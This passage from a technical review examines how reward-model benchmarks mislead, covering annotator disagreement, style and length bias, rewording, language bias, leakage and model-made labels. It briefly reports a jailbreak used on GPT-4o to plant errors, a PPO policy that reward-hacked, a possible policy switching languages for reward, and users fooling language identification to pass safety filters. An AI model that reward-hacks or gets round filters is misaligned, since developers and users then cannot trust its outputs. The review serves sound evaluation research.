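The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the items, so a pool's majority view often depends on how the tester breaks ties. Depending on the tie-breaking rule, the pools named opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of all comparisons. Jha's main analysis avoids this problem by using only the 2,885 items on which both experts agreed and both crowdworkers agreed. The pools gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these items, counting ties, and named opposite winners on 9.2%. On MT-Bench, the benchmark's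 creators and its recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items.

Jha considers 9.2% a minimum, because items on which both pools are unanimous are probably easier than average. But the figure doesn't establish that experts and crowdworkers want different things. Suppose both pools came from a single population in which 80% of people prefer response A. Two people would both choose A 64% of the time and both choose B 4% of the time. Among items on which both pools were unanimous, the pools would choose opposite winners 11% of the time. A fairer test would be to regroup the four annotators into two pairs, each with one expert and one crowdworker, and check whether reversals became rarer. Jha reports no such comparison, so some or all of the 9.2% could be ordinary disagreement between individuals.

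### Why a stable leaderboard doesn't show reliable labels

Despite these reversals, the experts' and the crowdworkers' labels ranked the six language models in the same order. The same was true on MT-Bench. These matching rankings don't prove that the choice of annotators is unimportant.

A leaderboard can stay the same when individual verdicts change, because the reversals can cancel out. Suppose annotators compare two chatbots 1,000 times, and a new pool of annotators reverses 92 verdicts. If 46 reversals favour each chatbot, the win rate doesn't change. If 56 favour one and 36 favour the other, it moves by only two points. But reward model training and ranking tests use each label separately. A reward model that reproduced the experts' verdicts on all 2,885 items would contradict the crowdworkers' choice of winner on 9.2% of them, even if the leaderboard didn't change.

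The order can also stay the same because the models are far apart. Changing the pool shifted each model's win rate with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, so the gap between two models shifted with a standard deviation of about 2.6. The closest pair was 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. When Jha resampled the items, at least one model changed position in 28% of the samples.

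When more models fall within the same range of win rates, the gaps between them are smaller. Jha estimates that a shift of the same size would displace at least one model with probability 86% on a leaderboard of ten models and 99.97% on one of twenty. These figures assume evenly spaced models and independent shifts. Jha supports the formula by noting that it gives 28% for six models, the same as the resampling. But the six real models weren't evenly spaced, and with their actual gaps the formula gives about 61%. The exact probabilities are doubtful, but the general conclusion is sound because large public leaderboards have many models within a point or two of each other.

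How often a language-model judge agrees with people also depends on which pool of people it is compared with. Jha tested two Qwen models and one Gemma model on 2,500 items each, presenting every pair in both orders. The three judges agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points, on items where their verdicts were the same in both orders. On all items, the difference was 2 to 4 points, and for two of the judges it was not clearly above zero. One possible reason is that developers train such models mostly on crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha couldn't test this.

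The judges were inconsistent whichever pool supplied the labels. Swapping the order of the two responses reversed their verdicts on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of items. One judge kept only 47.2% of its verdicts when asked for a bare answer instead of a structured one. Both effects are much larger than the judges' tendency to side with the crowd, so anyone using a language model to produce reference labels should at least present every pair in both orders.

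### When responses are close in quality

Most preference datasets have too few ratings per item to show whether people are split 60–40 or 90–10. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 25 ratings per item on open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Annotators rated 15 responses to each of 50 prompts on a five-point scale and compared 10 pairs of responses per prompt, for 31,250 labels in all. They often disagreed, and on some pairs their answers were spread almost evenly across the options.

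The team then compared average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six leading reward models and four language-model judges. The language models' scores were based on how predictable each response was to the model. All three kinds of score correlated less with human ratings when responses were similar in quality or when annotators disagreed. The result held when the team selected these subsets of responses in other ways.

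Jiang and colleagues attribute this to training on pairs with clear winners. That may be partly right, but correlations also fall automatically when the responses differ less. Even an average of 25 ratings is imprecise. If 60% of 25 people prefer one response, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points, so the true majority could favour the other. Some of the weaker agreement must therefore come from imprecision in the human averages. A fair test would split the 25 annotators into two groups and check whether the correlation between their averages falls as much as the reward models' correlations do.

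### Noise or real difference

One of the two main views of annotator disagreement is that each pair has a better response and annotators sometimes miss it. Annotator reliability models such as Dawid–Skene assume this. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that reward models can memorise wrong labels. Its estimates of the share of wrong labels in public datasets range from 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF and 3.6% in HelpSteer to 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP.

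The highest of these estimates, 48% for SHP, is hard to accept as an error rate. If that many labels were randomly reversed, the dataset would contain almost no information about preferences. Yet in Pukdee and colleagues' experiment, a reward model trained on SHP did better on UltraFeedback than one trained on HH-RLHF. Many of the labels counted as noise are probably legitimate choices that a typical rater wouldn't make.

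The other view is that people want different things, and that a majority label discards what the minority wants. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) survey more than 110 works on annotator disagreement and describe a shift towards this view. They trace disagreement to the text, the task and the annotators, and distinguish systematic differences, which a model can learn, from random ones. For example, people's moral values affect what they find offensive, whereas fatigue makes their answers less consistent.

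Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If each answer to a two-way question has the same chance of matching the person's settled view, that chance is about 85%. So even a reward model that perfectly predicted one person's settled views would match only about 85% of that person's labels on average.

The most direct way to separate noise from real disagreement is to ask the same people again. Annotators who change their answers were uncertain or careless, while those who repeat them probably hold a different view. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues instead looked for cycles in the designers' majority preferences. They expected rival groups with different tastes to produce more cycles than random rankings, which produce one on 21% of prompts. They found cycles on 6–15% of prompts and concluded that the designers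 shared a weak common taste and that the remaining disagreement was noise.

The low cycle rates are decent evidence against several incompatible tastes, but they can't rule out two groups with different tastes. If three designers share one ranking and the other two share another, the three win every vote, so no cycle can occur.

### Majority labels and soft labels

If disagreement is noise, it makes sense to collect more votes and score the reward model against the majority. But if people really do prefer different responses, the model should predict the share who prefer each one. A *soft label* records this share, for example 0.6 for response A instead of "A is better".

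Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, and three reward models predict different shares:

| Predicted share preferring A | Against the majority label | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Right | 0 | 0.67 |
| 95% | Right | 0.12 | 1.23 |
| 45% | Wrong | 0.02 | 0.72 |

The second model scores better than the third on the majority label but worse on the soft label. Cross-entropy, the average Bradley–Terry loss over everyone's choices, can't fall below 0.67 here even for a perfect prediction, just as agreement has a ceiling. For best-of-N sampling, the majority label is the more relevant test, because the third model would select the response that most people like less. Soft labels are more useful when the size of the reward matters, as in PPO, because the second model would push the policy hard towards a response that 40% of people like less.

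Soft labels need several votes per pair. With four votes and a true share of 60%, chance adds an average of 0.06 to the squared error, more than the third model's actual error. This addition is the same for every reward model, but it makes small differences between them harder to detect.

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) trained several reward models so that the share of models preferring a response matches the share of people who do. In the example above, three of five models should prefer A. They proved that the number of models needed grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error. On four datasets, two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single reward model.

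But that comparison treats the single model's output as a yes-or-no vote. A single Bradley–Terry model that predicted 60% would also have no error on this pair. Using several models helps instead because each can represent one consistent point of view and be used to train a separate policy, so users can choose among policies or see a range of answers.

### Reward models that predict disagreement

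A Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by moving two scores closer together. It gives A and B a score gap of about 0.4 when 60% of people prefer A, whether everyone finds the two almost equally good or some people love A and others hate it. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, address this with a model that gives each response a mean score $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, which measures how much opinions of it vary. The predicted preference is

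$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

This is Thurstone's model without the simplifying assumption that every response has the same standard deviation. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predictions unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine the scale of either.

The team solves this with *anchors*, which are labels showing whether a response clears a low bar $\tau_1$ and a high bar $\tau_2$. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the normal-distribution values for the shares of people who think it clears each bar, then

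$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1$$

In this example, the low bar is at 0 and the high bar is at 1. If 84% of people think a response clears the low bar and 50% think it clears the high bar, $z_1$ is 1 and $z_2$ is 0, so $r$ and $s$ are both 1. If only 69% think another response clears the low bar and 50% think it clears the high bar, $r$ is still 1 but $s$ is 2. The two responses are equally good on average, but people disagree more about the second.

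The team trained such models on four datasets with several votes per pair. With a 3-billion-parameter base model and HelpSteer3 data, the best version reached 83.8% on RewardBench, compared with 79.4% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels and 77.7% for one trained on majority labels. The gains were less consistent on the human votes in Frick and colleagues' benchmark. When trained on MultiPref data, the same version scored 58.2% there, slightly below the soft-label Bradley–Terry model's 59.3%.

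It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from modelling variance. The anchor labels came from a strong existing reward model or from DeepSeek judges, and the baselines didn't use them. A model with variance but no anchors did about as well as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Giving the anchor labels to a model without variance would show whether the extra supervision alone explains the gains.

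The downstream results are more favourable to soft labels, although another reward model was used instead of human judges. Bradley–Terry models trained on soft labels and on majority labels did about equally well under best-of-N sampling. Under PPO, the policy trained with the majority-label model soon got worse, which the team attributes to reward hacking. The anchored models did best in both tests.

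Best-of-N results also improved when the team subtracted some of the standard deviation from the mean. If all of it were subtracted, the two responses in the example would score 0 and −1, so the less divisive one would win. Subtracting it reduces the risk of choosing a response that the reward model has overrated. It also favours answers that nobody dislikes much over answers that some people love, and a developer of a creative-writing tool might want the opposite.

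### Scoring groups separately

A soft label shows how many people disagree, but not who they are. Suppose 45 of 50 crowdworkers prefer A, but only 15 of 50 experts do. The overall split is 60–40, so a single reward model can match at most 60% of the individual choices, by choosing A. That matches 90% of the crowdworkers but only 30% of the experts. A reward model given each person's group as an input could match 90% of the crowdworkers and 70% of the experts, or 80% overall.

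Reporting accuracy separately for each group would reveal differences between groups, but the smaller samples make each result less precise. At around 70% accuracy, dividing 1,000 labels among five equal groups increases the margin of error from about 3 percentage points to 6. Testers also need to know who gave each label, and many datasets don't preserve this.

Choosing the groups is even harder. Xu and Jurgens warn that demographic categories explain disagreement in some tasks but not others, and that people in the same category often disagree. A reward model that treats everyone in a category alike may reproduce stereotypes instead of representing minority views. Xu and Jurgens also point out that reporting a gap between groups doesn't establish what a fair result would be.

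Testers can avoid categories by scoring a model against each person separately. Lo, Casola and colleagues propose this for text classifiers in *PERSEVAL*, and Personalized RewardBench does something similar for reward models by listing what each user wants. But different ways of scoring such predictions can favour different models. *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) compared five models designed to account for differences between annotators on four datasets, and none was consistently best even on a single measure.

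## How a ranking test set can mislead

A reward model can have high ranking accuracy without judging answers well. The better responses in a test set may share a feature, such as length, that a reward model can detect more easily than quality. The pairs may also differ from those the model scores in use, or the labels may come from another model with similar faults. Collecting more votes on each pair reduces the noise from annotator disagreement but wouldn't fix most of these problems.

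### Style and length

People often prefer longer answers, so a reward model that responds only to length will match many of their choices. Frick and colleagues built a dummy reward model that always scores the longer answer higher, and it agreed with 59.8% of the human votes in their benchmark. Five trained reward models did worse, including one with 340 billion parameters.

The team also calculated accuracy on the pairs where people had chosen the shorter answer:

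| Reward model | All votes | Votes for the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 55.8% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 62.9% | 39.2% |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 45.8% |
| Always the longer answer | 59.8% | 6.1% |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 62.7% |

Starling-RM-34B beats Nemotron-340B overall but is 23 points behind on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer. The second comparison is a little unfair because it selects pairs by how people voted. If most people want the fuller answer to a question, a reward model that correctly predicts the majority will mispredict the votes of everyone else.

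*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by controlling style. It includes a good and a bad response to each of 1,327 prompts, and GPT-4o produced three versions of each response: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every good version with every bad one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The good response has the richer style in the three "easy" comparisons, the styles match in the three "normal" ones, and the bad response has the richer style in the three "hard" ones.

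| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Scoring by style alone | 100% | 50% | 0% |

The Skywork model had the best average of the nearly 40 models tested. If its accuracies are converted to log-odds, the scale on which Bradley–Terry scores add up, a better answer and a richer style each add about 1.1, so a good answer in plain text and a bad answer with rich formatting get roughly the same score. On hard comparisons in mathematics, the model's accuracy was only 28.4%.

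SOLAR has the opposite bias and tends to give plainer text higher scores. It therefore does best on the hard comparisons, which makes hard accuracy alone a poor measure of resistance to style. The gap between easy and hard accuracy is more informative.

RM-Bench's labels record which response is correct or safe, so they don't measure how much formatting people want. Rewriting a response may also remove the mistake that made it bad. That could be one reason Land and Bikel's statistical check flagged 32% of the benchmark's hard chat items as suspect.

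It is also unclear whether RM-Bench predicts downstream results better than RewardBench. Liu, Yao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 with the performance of PPO-trained policies, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. They used four reward models and three kinds of task, which gives only 12 data points, and neither the correlations nor the difference between them is statistically significant. They also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, which may have raised RM-Bench's correlation.

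Testers can also correct existing votes for style instead of building special pairs. LMSYS introduced style control, described earlier, to Chatbot Arena in *Does style matter?* (2024), partly to find out why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. Correcting for length and Markdown changed the ranking of language models.

The effect was much smaller in Frick and colleagues' experiment with nine DPO-trained policies. Controlling for style reduced the best policy's lead over the unmodified Llama model from 38 points to 32, so most of that lead came from something other than length and Markdown. It also reduced the correlation between the reward models' pairwise accuracy and the policies' scores from 0.71 to 0.66. The voters' shared taste in style may therefore explain some of the agreement between the ranking test and the downstream test, but apparently only a little.

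Style control needs no new votes, but its weakness is that the styles were not assigned at random. Arena, which later extended the method to sentiment, warns that positive wording may go along with better answers, in which case controlling for it would overcorrect.

### Rewording

A good reward model should rank two responses the same way after a change that doesn't affect which is better. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench's items in 28 ways, such as paraphrasing them, adding typing errors, putting spaces around punctuation and renaming the variables in code. They tested ten leading reward models, and accuracy fell substantially across models of different types and sizes. Of the seven that output a score, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

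In every RewardBench mathematics pair, the correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the incorrect one puts it under an "Answer" heading. A reward model could therefore get a perfect score just by choosing the boxed answer. Swapping the two formats cut one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. That is still well above chance, so the model wasn't relying on the format alone.

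Ordinary differences in wording probably do less damage than the average drop suggests. For a reward model that the team trained themselves, paraphrasing reduced accuracy by 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the category, while the other changes reduced it by 9 to 22. Some of those other changes were deliberately adversarial, such as one that added the comment "bad" to every line of the correct code and "good" to every line of the incorrect code. Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the meaning, because the team generated them with a language model and checked only a small number by hand.

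Testers can deal with this by scoring several versions of each item, which costs extra computation and some checking. Developers can also train the reward model to be more consistent. Wu and colleagues paraphrased each training response $y$ to get $\tilde y$, then minimised

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

where $s$ is the human rating. The second term penalises different scores for the same content, and $\alpha$, which they set to 10, controls the strength of the penalty.

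| Category | Original items: standard | Original items: with penalty | Altered items: standard | Altered items: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

A developer who looked only at the original items would reject the penalty in every category, although it improved accuracy on altered items in three of the four. In the fourth, safety, accuracy fell on both kinds of items, perhaps because the training data contained no examples specifically about safety.

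The penalty also seemed to help downstream. Responses chosen by the more consistent reward model, or written by a model trained with it, won up to 59% of comparisons against those obtained with the standard reward model. However, the judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had also written the training paraphrases, so human judges would provide a better check.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since used reWordBench to compare three ways of training reward models. If developers start tuning their models to reWordBench's 28 changes, testers will need new ones.

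### Language

Ranking accuracy can't detect an error that affects both responses in a pair equally. If a reward model adds a bonus to everything written in Hindi, the bonus cancels when both responses are in Hindi.

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) found such differences in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, using professionally translated versions of RewardBench in 23 languages. Four reward models tended to give the same content higher scores in Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew than in English, French and Italian. Languages with less text on the web generally got higher scores (a Spearman correlation of −0.81). The reward models also tended to give higher scores to text that was less predictable to them, but this didn't fully explain the differences between languages.

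These differences matter when a developer accepts every response that scores above a fixed threshold, as some safety filters do. On safety items, one Skywork reward model ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly. With a single threshold for all languages, 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones passed. One poor answer to a loaded question about free speech scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian.

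The consequences for training are less clear. Best-of-N sampling and GRPO compare responses to the same prompt, so a bonus that all of them share does no harm. Zhou, Resck and colleagues warn that a policy might learn to earn more reward by switching languages. But their main experiment translated the prompt and the response together, so the shift they measured could depend only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model leaves such shifts arbitrary. Testing the warning directly would require keeping the prompt in English and translating only the response.

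Subtracting a separate offset for each language reduced the gap in acceptance rates by 60.9% on average. This correction relies on language-identification software, which users can fool. In a test on prompts with Hindi content inside an English frame, a standard tool labelled 44% of them as English. Applying the English threshold to such prompts raised acceptance from 50% to 75%.

### Deliberate errors

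Some test sets create rejected responses by damaging good ones. The RM-Bench team used a jailbreak to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers to its chat questions. Frick and colleagues object that deliberate errors don't represent the responses a reward model scores during RLHF. A reward model might learn to recognise signs of deliberate damage and still miss a policy's own mistakes.

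Deliberate errors can be hard to spot. In one RM-Bench example, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the incorrect one says it illustrates entanglement. A reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the incorrect one 4.47, but it gave a longer version of the incorrect answer 4.66.

The available comparisons suggest but don't prove that natural errors are harder for reward models to detect than deliberate ones. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B averaged 69.5% on RM-Bench's chat questions, where the errors were deliberate, but 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code, where GPT-4o made the errors on its own. Either the subject or the kind of error could explain this difference equally well. A fair test would need both kinds of error on the same prompts.

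Frick and colleagues collected natural errors by sampling 32 responses to each prompt from a language model and checking them with answer keys or test programs. They dropped most prompts that the model nearly always got right or wrong. On pairs of responses to the remaining prompts, the best dedicated reward model chose the correct mathematics answer 79% of the time.

Even with natural errors, how hard they are to spot depends on which model made them. All 13 trained reward models tested were worse at separating right from wrong answers when GPT-4o-mini wrote them than when the smaller Gemma-2-9B did. For Athene-RM-70B, the area under the ROC curve was 0.65 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.71 with Gemma, where 0.5 means random scores and 1 means perfect separation. The two models' prompts weren't identical, but the consistency across reward models suggests that a test built from a weaker model's mistakes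 can be too easy.

This method works only for questions with checkable answers. For open-ended requests, people have to judge the new samples and do it again when the policy changes.

### Leakage and saturation

Once a test set is public, its prompts can end up in training data, as *Skywork-Reward* found with RewardBench. A reward model may then reproduce labels it has seen instead of judging the responses. In the extreme case Wu and colleagues describe, a model that has memorised every item would score 100% on the original test and 0% on a reworded one. A drop after rewording suggests leakage but doesn't prove it, because a reward model that has never seen the items may also be sensitive to wording.

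Land and Bikel found that one Skywork model agreed unusually often with wrong labels. This is stronger evidence, since a model that scored the responses on their merits should often disagree with those labels.

A test can also become too easy. In March 2025, Wu and colleagues reported that reward models were reaching 95% or more on RewardBench. At 95%, a reward model gets only about 150 of the 2,985 pairs wrong, and the margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points. Pairs with wrong or debatable labels make up a larger share of the remaining errors, so raising the score by the last few points may not be worthwhile.

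This helps explain why, among the nine popular reward models in Frick and colleagues' experiment, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce policies that people rated lower. RewardBench is still useful for identifying poor reward models. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested reward models and language-model judges on long research reports. The results followed much the same trend as scores on both versions of RewardBench, but the differences between models on the original version were small.

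New prompts are the obvious remedy. RewardBench 2 uses mostly unreleased questions, and Frick and colleagues point out that they can collect new Arena votes at any time. But each new edition makes old scores harder to compare with new ones. Keeping the test secret would protect it for longer, but outsiders then couldn't check the labels.

### Labels from other models

Many test sets that researchers describe as human preferences depend partly on language models. In *Elephant in the Room*, for example, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) "cleaned" HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human choices, by asking GPT-4 four times which response in each pair was better. They kept pairs on which GPT-4 gave the same answer at least three times, even when that contradicted the human label, and dropped pairs on which it split two to two.

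This removes real mistakes, but it also lets GPT-4 decide what counts as a human preference. A reward model can then score well by matching GPT-4's preferences. Starling-34B, from a project that used AI feedback for training, had the highest score on the mixed test set, at 80.2%. It also did fairly well on Frick and colleagues' human votes, so its lead doesn't necessarily come from matching GPT-4.

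Model judges can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared model judges' preferences with more concrete measures of alignment and found no correlation.

DeepResearch RewardBench is a good test of whether human checking solves the problem. It contains 331 sets of two, three or four research reports on the same question. Gemini-2.5-Pro or o3-mini scored the reports using detailed criteria, and the scores determined the correct order. To remove the length shortcut, the team kept only sets whose reports differed in length by no more than 10%, which left 33 sets of four. Three annotators who had doctorates or were studying for them then ranked the reports in each set. They agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion.

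General-purpose language models did better on this benchmark than dedicated reward models. Since language models had produced the labels, the result could be circular. Liu, Zhong and colleagues reply that neither of the two main judges was among the 19 models tested. GPT-4.1 was tested, but it had scored only some of the items at an early stage. They add that people verified all the labels, and that dedicated reward models, which have no connection to the judges, ranked in a consistent order across the subsets.

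The results give this defence only partial support:

| Model | Pairs | Best of three | Connection with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.9% | 60.1% | Scored some items |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 87.5% | 79.7% | A related model, K2-Thinking, helped filter items |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 81.9% | 91.3% | Related to Gemini-2.5-Pro |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 81.3% | 84.8% | None reported |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.1% | 66.7% | None reported |

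The three models with the highest scores on pairs were all connected with the labelling, and the team doesn't mention the Kimi connection in its defence. But favouritism wouldn't explain why GPT-4.1 did badly on sets of three. Qwen has no reported connection and still beat the best dedicated reward model by 13 points on pairs. The advantage of general-purpose models therefore doesn't depend on a connection with the labelling, although language models from different companies may still have some preferences in common.

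Human checking doesn't rule out a shared error, because the team removed items on which the annotators completely disagreed with the AI scores. The benchmark therefore can't contain cases where people clearly prefer one report and the AI judges prefer the other, which are the cases that would expose such an error. Having people rank the reports first, without filtering by the AI scores, would be better but expensive, since most reports are between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long and even qualified readers often disagree about them.

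### A checklist for reading an agreement figure

- Compare the figure with a simple rule on the same pairs. An accuracy of 65% is less impressive if choosing the longer answer gets 60%.
- Look for separate results on pairs where the worse response is longer or better formatted, and on pairs where it is shorter or plainer.
- See whether the testers reworded the items. If the reward model will score several languages against one threshold, look for acceptance rates in each language as well.
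- Find out where the rejected responses came from. Mistakes by a model similar to the policy are the most relevant.
- Check whether the test set was public before the reward model's training data was collected.
- Find out who or what chose the labels, which items the testers removed, and whether any model they tested is related to the labeller.
- Compare the lead over the next reward model with the margin of error, counting prompts rather than pairs if each prompt supplies several pairs.
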